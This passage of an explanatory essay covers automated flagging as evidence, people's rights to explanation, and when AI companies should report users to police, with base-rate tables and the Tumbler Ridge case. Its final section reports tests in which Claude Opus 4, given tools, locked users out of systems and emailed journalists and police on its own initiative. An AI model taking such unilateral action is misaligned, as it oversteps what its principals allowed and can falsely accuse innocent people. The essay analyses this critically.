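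In June, the committee that oversees the rules sent the draft back for further study, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The advisory committee planned a small conference on it for autumn 2026, but Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. The rule also would not affect most of the cases described earlier, because it covers evidence at trial in federal courts, while police mainly use face matches to get warrants, often from state judges.

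English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless someone produces evidence that it was not. Prosecutors had to prove that the computer was working properly until Parliament repealed the requirement in 1999. The Post Office then prosecuted hundreds of people who ran its branches, using shortfalls recorded by its faulty Horizon accounting system, and defendants had little means of finding the faults. Between January and April 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change the presumption, but it was still the law at the end of that year.

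The presumption does not settle whether a flag is correct, because a mass screen can work as its designers intended and still produce mostly false flags.

### What the person flagged can ask

People who lose a payment or a loan because of a flag need to know which facts about them produced it and how to correct those facts. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally forbids decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. It allows exceptions, usually with a right to have a person review the decision. Agencies and companies often reply that their systems only advise and a person decides.

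The EU Court of Justice limited this defence in *SCHUFA* (2023). A bank refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision, but the Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the customer could not have got an explanation from either company, because the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA denied making a decision.

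By the same reasoning, a fraud score that caseworkers almost always follow could count as a decision, even if a caseworker signs every letter. The Court did not say how closely officials must follow a score for it to count as a decision, but an agency could count how often its caseworkers depart from the score.

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerned a customer who was refused a mobile phone contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer was entitled to a clear account of which personal data the system had used and how, and that a complex formula would not be enough. It suggested that the company could explain how different data would have changed the result.

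These rulings do not bind British agencies, but such an explanation would have been useful in HMRC's child benefit exercise. A letter saying "an airline recorded you leaving on 3 May, and we have no record of your return" would let a mother who came home by ferry see the mistake. It should also say how often such flags are wrong, because a parent who knows that most flagged families were still eligible has more reason to challenge the decision.

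Police investigations fall under a separate EU directive, which lets governments delay or restrict what the police tell suspects. Someone the police flagged and then stopped investigating may therefore never find out.

### What the public can count

Residents need to know how many searches the police run, but not who the police searched for. In Middleburg Heights, a Cleveland suburb of 15,000 people, police ran 1,377 face searches in 2025, mostly for theft, according to News 5 Cleveland's *Northeast Ohio police lean more on facial recognition technology*. One search returned 284 leads. The fusion centre ran 975 searches for 158 police agencies in nearly six months, and officials refused to name the agencies. Cleveland's public safety director said the city was not using the technology, although a Cleveland detective had relied on it in Tolbert's case.

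An annual report would also need outcomes like those in Fargo's monthly reviews, broken down by type of case and threshold. It should count unresolved cases separately, as in the model disclosure, so that they aren't treated as correct.

### Reasons for disclosing less

Companies' concern that disclosure would reveal trade secrets is fair for source code, but the police already hold most of the facts in the model disclosure, including the threshold, the edits, the candidate list and the record of past searches. Courts can also protect trade secrets. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court let defence experts examine the source code of a DNA analysis program under an order that kept it confidential. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the EU Court held that a company claiming trade secrecy must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs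 secrecy against the person's right to an explanation.

Disclosure can also help people evade a system. A welfare agency that published its exact rules would show fraudsters how to stay just under the cut-off, and one that told claimants it checks airline records would encourage some to travel by ferry. But publishing how often flags are right doesn't help fraudsters in this way. An agency can keep its rules private and still tell each person which record led to their flag once it proposes to act against them. The police may need to wait longer to avoid alerting a suspect, but that doesn't justify withholding the facts from the judge who decides on a warrant.

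The concern about confusing jurors is harder to answer, because both figures in Puckett's case, 1 in 3 and 1 in 1.1 million, could have misled them. Counts of people are probably safer than rates, as Thompson and Schumann's experiment suggested. But a statement such as "we put forward 200 people, and at least 110 were the wrong person" describes other cases, so jurors would still have to combine it with the evidence in this one.

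Telling the jury about the search can also harm the defendant by hinting at an earlier arrest, much as Morton feared with DNA databases. Prosecutors should therefore disclose the whole search to the defence, and the defence should decide whether the jury hears about it.

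## When should an AI company report a user to the police?

When an AI company flags a conversation, its staff decide whether to report it to anyone outside the company. There is usually no crime yet, so the police aren't asking for the record. If staff report too readily, they send police to the homes of harmless people such as novelists and angry teenagers, but if they report too rarely, they may read a killer's messages and tell nobody.

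### From a message to a police referral

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company flags and reviews ChatGPT conversations. Automated systems scan what people write and upload, using classifiers (programs trained to sort text or images into categories), reasoning models, blocklists and *hash matching*, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files. Trained staff then read the flagged conversation in context, along with relevant patterns in the user's earlier behaviour. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or refer the case for deeper investigation, in which staff estimate the risk using structured criteria and consult mental health and behavioural experts on difficult cases.

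OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", even if the user has not mentioned a target, a weapon or a date. Users can appeal against a ban, but OpenAI describes no way to appeal against a police referral, and users may never learn that they were referred.

Cloud storage companies scan images in similar ways. Hash matching finds copies of known child abuse images and, like a full DNA profile, almost never matches by coincidence. A classifier that looks for new images makes many more mistakes because it must infer what each image shows. American law requires companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material they find, but doesn't require them to search for it. No similar federal duty covers planned violence. A company may give the police a user's messages if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or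 serious injury, and it sets its own criteria for doing so.

### A billion users

Suppose a chatbot has a billion users, 1,000 of whom are planning violence. In a year, a classifier flags 90% of the planners and 0.1% of everyone else. That makes 900 true flags and about a million false ones, so about one in 1,100 flagged users is planning violence.

A false positive rate of 0.1% per user is harder to achieve than it sounds. If a typical user sends 1,000 messages a year, the classifier can wrongly flag only about one message in a million. Spending five minutes on each of a million flagged conversations would take about 50 people a year.

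The table shows what happens if engineers cut the false positive rate tenfold, and if staff at each stage of review keep 90% of the true flags and reject 90% of the false ones.

| Who is still flagged | Planning violence | Not planning violence | Share planning violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 900 | 1,000,000 | 0.09% |
| Original classifier, then staff review | 810 | 100,000 | 0.8% |
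| Better classifier | 900 | 100,000 | 0.9% |
| Better classifier, then staff review | 810 | 10,000 | 7.5% |
| The same, then a deeper investigation | 729 | 1,000 | 42% |

A tenfold better classifier and a good reviewer help about equally, and the company needs both. Even then, more than half of the people left after the deeper investigation are innocent. The reviewers may be less accurate than assumed here, since both they and the classifier can flag a draft of a thriller about a school shooting.

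The figure of 1,000 planners is a guess. With 100 planners, the share in the last row falls to about 7%, and with 10,000 it rises to 88%. A company that refers people to the police could narrow this range by asking what officers found.

### What OpenAI knew before Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and 11-year-old brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She then shot dead five students and an educator at the local secondary school before killing herself. About 25 other people were injured, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

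OpenAI's software had detected her ChatGPT account in June 2025, and staff had reviewed it. They banned the account but did not refer it to the police because they saw no "credible and imminent planning", according to a letter to Canada's AI minister from the company's vice president of global policy (O'Leary, 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that some safety staff had wanted to alert the police.

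She got around the ban by opening a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI discovered only after the police released her name. Vennavally-Rao (2026), in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*, reports that the journalist Mark Follman reviewed large parts of both accounts and found long fantasies about mass killing, discussions of firearms and explosives, and violent images that she had uploaded. On the day of the attack, she asked about the timing of past shootings. OpenAI declined to answer when Follman asked whether its systems had ever flagged the second account.

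O'Leary wrote in the letter that OpenAI had loosened its referral criteria in the preceding months, so that a referral no longer required a user to have discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. The company also promised a direct contact point for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic reviews of the thresholds in its automated systems. O'Leary wrote that under the new criteria, the company would refer the June 2025 account if it found the account today.

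That commitment is hard to assess without knowing how many other accounts would meet the new criteria. We now know that this account belonged to a killer, but in June 2025 it was one of an unknown number of accounts with violent conversations, and most of their owners presumably never hurt anyone. The letter doesn't include the number of such accounts. OpenAI could estimate how many would meet the new criteria by applying them to a sample of the accounts it banned in 2025.

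The number alone would not excuse the decision. OpenAI had already judged her conversations serious enough to ban her, and after the ban it could no longer monitor an account in which her plans might have become clearer. In September 2026 British Columbia sued the company in California for failing to warn the police, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). It is uncertain whether a warning would have prevented the attack. The police would have had eight months, but they might have visited once, found no crime and left.

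### What false reports cost

In the best-known case of a false accusation from scanning, a San Francisco father photographed his toddler's swollen genitals in February 2021 because a nurse had asked for pictures before a video consultation. A doctor prescribed antibiotics. Two days later, Google disabled the father's account. Kashmir Hill reported in the New York Times in 2022 that Google's software had flagged the photographs, the company had reported him, and the San Francisco police had obtained warrants for his data. The investigator concluded that he had committed no crime. Google still refused to restore the account, and he lost years of emails and photographs along with his phone number.

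The software correctly detected that the pictures showed a naked child. By Hill's account, a Google moderator would have looked at them before the company made its report, but the pictures could not show why the user had taken them. The police cleared him because they had more evidence than the pictures. By keeping its ban in place after that, Google treated its own flag as better evidence than the investigation.

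In the United States, such reports go to the CyberTipline, run by the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). It received 21.3 million reports in 2025. NCMEC escalated more than 53,000 of them, about one in 400, because they were urgent or a child was in imminent danger. The system exists to find these cases, and the other reports make that harder.

According to NCMEC, 1.5 million of the reports it received in 2025 had some connection with generative AI. Amazon AI Services sent more than 1.1 million of these after it detected possible abuse images in data meant for training AI models. None of Amazon's reports contained information that would help the police find an offender or a victim, and NCMEC told Senator Charles Grassley that "zero" of them were actionable (The Washington Times, 2026). Of the remaining 400,000 or so, more than 182,000 concerned people who possessed,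 made or tried to make AI-generated abuse images.

The images in Amazon's reports may have been real, so the reports were not necessarily false. They accused nobody, so they harmed no innocent suspect, but they took up space in a queue that also held urgent cases. The Washington Times describes a different failure at some other technology companies, which sent investigators "innocuous" pictures of children or adults and distracted them from valid cases.

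The problem is older than generative AI. A Stanford Internet Observatory report cites the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children's finding that only 49% of the reports it received in 2022 were actionable. In the others, the company had supplied too little information or the abuse image was already circulating widely. People often share such images in outrage, which is still illegal but is poor evidence that the sender is a danger to a child.

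Skipping human review can also slow an investigation. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), a federal appeals court held that investigators needed a warrant to open files that Google had reported after a hash match but that no employee had viewed.

### Deriving the threshold

Let p be the probability that a flagged user will commit violence unless someone intervenes. C1 is the harm of reporting an innocent person, and C2 is the harm of not reporting a guilty one. Reporting everyone in this position causes an average harm of (1 − p) × C1 per person, and staying silent causes p × C2. Reporting is better when p × C2 is larger than (1 − p) × C1, which rearranges to the rule given earlier for any step against a flagged person:

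p > C1 / (C1 + C2)

C2 should include only the harm that a report would have prevented. If the police would stop one planned killing in five after a report, C2 is a fifth of the harm of a killing. C1 should include both the harm to the person accused and the police time that a false report takes from other cases.

In this illustration, one wrongful arrest counts as 1 unit of harm and one killing as 100. The table compares three options for a company. The harms and the shares prevented are guesses.

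| Step | C1 | Killings prevented | C2 | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot directs the user to a crisis line | 0.001 | 1% | 1 | 0.1% |
| Welfare check at the user's home | 0.05 | 10% | 10 | 0.5% |
| Report that leads to an arrest | 1 | 20% | 20 | 4.8% |

In a welfare check, police officers or health workers visit someone to see whether they are safe, without accusing them of anything. A check is less likely than an arrest to prevent a killing, but it does so much less harm to an innocent person that its threshold is about a tenth as high. If armed officers arrive expecting a gunman, however, the check can end in violence, and C1 is then much closer to its value for an arrest. A company therefore needs to know who will carry out the check when it refers someone.

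A milder option also raises the threshold for the harsher one. After the better classifier and one staff review, 7.5% of the people flagged are planning violence, which is above the 4.8% threshold for an arrest. But a welfare check is the better choice, because it prevents half as many killings as an arrest and does a twentieth of the harm to innocent people. On these figures, an arrest becomes the better choice only above 8.7%. After the deeper investigation, 42% of the people still flagged are planning violence, which is well above that level.

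These thresholds are for a single death. For an attack that kills eight people, as in Tumbler Ridge, the threshold for a welfare check falls to about 0.06%. With these weights, OpenAI should have asked for a check in June 2025 if at least one in 1,600 accounts as alarming as Van Rootselaar's leads to such an attack. Someone who counts a killing as only ten times as bad as a wrongful arrest would put the figure at about one in 160. In both cases, the fact that most of these users are harmless is not enough reason to stay silent, but it is a good reason to choose a step that harmless people would find tolerable.

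The police also hold evidence that a chatbot company lacks, such as earlier calls to an address or a registered gun. Suppose 40% of planners and 2% of other flagged users have a worrying record of this kind. If the company passed on the 10,810 users left after one staff review, and the police visited only those with such a record, they would visit 324 planners and 200 innocent people. Precision would rise from 7.5% to 62%. But the police would also receive the names of 10,000 innocent people, and perhaps their private conversations. To limit this, the company could send only names at first, and send a conversation only if the police find a worrying record.

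### Laws about reporting

A company weighs its own costs, which differ from society's. If it faces no consequences for attacks it failed to report, its private C2 is close to zero and it will report too little. If a law penalized companies for failing to report but not for false reports, a company's private C1 would be close to zero and it would report almost everyone. The lawsuit over Tumbler Ridge pushes companies toward reporting more users even without a new law.

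In June 2026 the Canadian government introduced Bill C-34, the *Safe Social Media Act* (Parliament of Canada, 2026). If a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, the bill would require a chatbot to interrupt the conversation immediately and direct the user to a crisis service where a human is available. The chatbot's operator would also have to submit a safety plan to a new regulator, including its criteria, "if any", for notifying the police, how many notifications it has made, which agencies it notified and in what circumstances.

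The bill's chatbot provisions require operators to publish their policies and statistics but not to report anyone, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)*. The regulator could impose penalties of up to the greater of 10 million Canadian dollars and 3% of worldwide revenue. For the most serious offences, courts could impose fines of up to the greater of 20 million dollars and 5% of that revenue. On 5 December 2026 the bill was still in committee, with amendments expected in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). Even if Parliament passes it, it may take years to come fully into force.

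Luke Neilson of the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a Canadian legal advocacy group campaigning against the bill, thinks it will increase false reports anyway. In *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, an article for the Epoch Times, he argues that vague duties and large fines will push companies to send "false positives" to the police to be safe. He also expects users to avoid legitimate subjects such as terrorism, crime and mental health, because a chatbot must scan lawful conversations to find the forbidden ones.

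The first worry is partly speculative, since a company could comply without making any police reports. But the bill gives companies no reason to limit their reports. It would require them to count how many people they report, but not how many of those reports proved justified. An amendment could add that second number, which companies could get from the police agencies they notify. The two numbers together would distinguish a company that reported 5,000 people, 20 of whom were planning violence, from one that reported 50 people, including the same 20.

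In the United States, MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* counts twelve state laws that require companion chatbots to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. Connecticut and Rhode Island extend the requirement to harm to others or imminent violence. A California State Assembly analysis describes a bill under which a chatbot would show a warning and a crisis line after a user's first credible statement of intent to harm themselves or others. After a second such statement within 72 hours, the chatbot would stop responding until a human moderator had reviewed the statement.

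Crisis messages and pauses have very low values of C1, so companies can use them on weak evidence. But they do little to stop someone who has decided to kill, and a person who has been interrupted once may be more careful about what they type. They suit the many users in distress, but a company still needs a separate test for the few it should report.

### When the model itself makes the accusation

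In all of these arrangements, people at the company decide whether to make a report. An AI agent that can send email could make one itself. In May 2025 Anthropic reported this behaviour in tests of its model Claude Opus 4. When testers gave the model command-line access, evidence of serious wrongdoing by its users and an instruction to take initiative, it often acted boldly, sometimes locking users out of systems or emailing journalists and the police.

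Anthropic has since told its models to treat reporting misconduct to outsiders without permission as essentially ruled out for now. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), the document Anthropic uses to shape Claude's values in training, accepts that a model could in principle be right to report severe misconduct this way once it has tried everything else. It rules this out for now because Claude's judgement is not yet good enough, mistakes could be very harmful, and society has no arrangements for handling accusations made by an AI. Claude can still object, refuse to continue, or use a reporting channel that someone with the authority to do so has opened for it.

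Base rates are a reason for caution about reporting users. Suppose a model handles 100 million office tasks a year, and 1,000 of them involve serious fraud. If it recognises 90% of the frauds and misreads one honest task in 10,000, it will send 900 correct accusations and about 10,000 false ones. A human whistleblower who has worked in an office for years can ask a colleague whether an odd payment has an innocent explanation, but a model often sees only a few files and cannot check. Every copy of the model also tends to make the same mistakes, so if it mistakes an unusual but legal accounting practice for fraud, it will accuse every firm that uses the practice. Someone could also plant false documents to make it accuse a rival.

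Some real frauds will stay hidden under this rule, as the constitution acknowledges when it describes the rule as a departure from how an exemplary professional would behave. The permitted channels are also weakest when they matter most, because the manager who could authorise a report may be the one committing the fraud. A channel to an independent reviewer, such as an auditor or the company's board, would lower C1 as a welfare check does, because the reviewer could look for an innocent explanation before anyone told the police.

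Nossel criticizes the constitution more broadly in *Claude's Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight*, describing it as about "vibes, not rights". She sits on the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions. Her criticism would matter more if Anthropic ever relaxed the rule on reporting. A person accused on the basis of a model's output would need to see the accusation and the evidence for it, and have someone other than Anthropic decide whether it was wrong.
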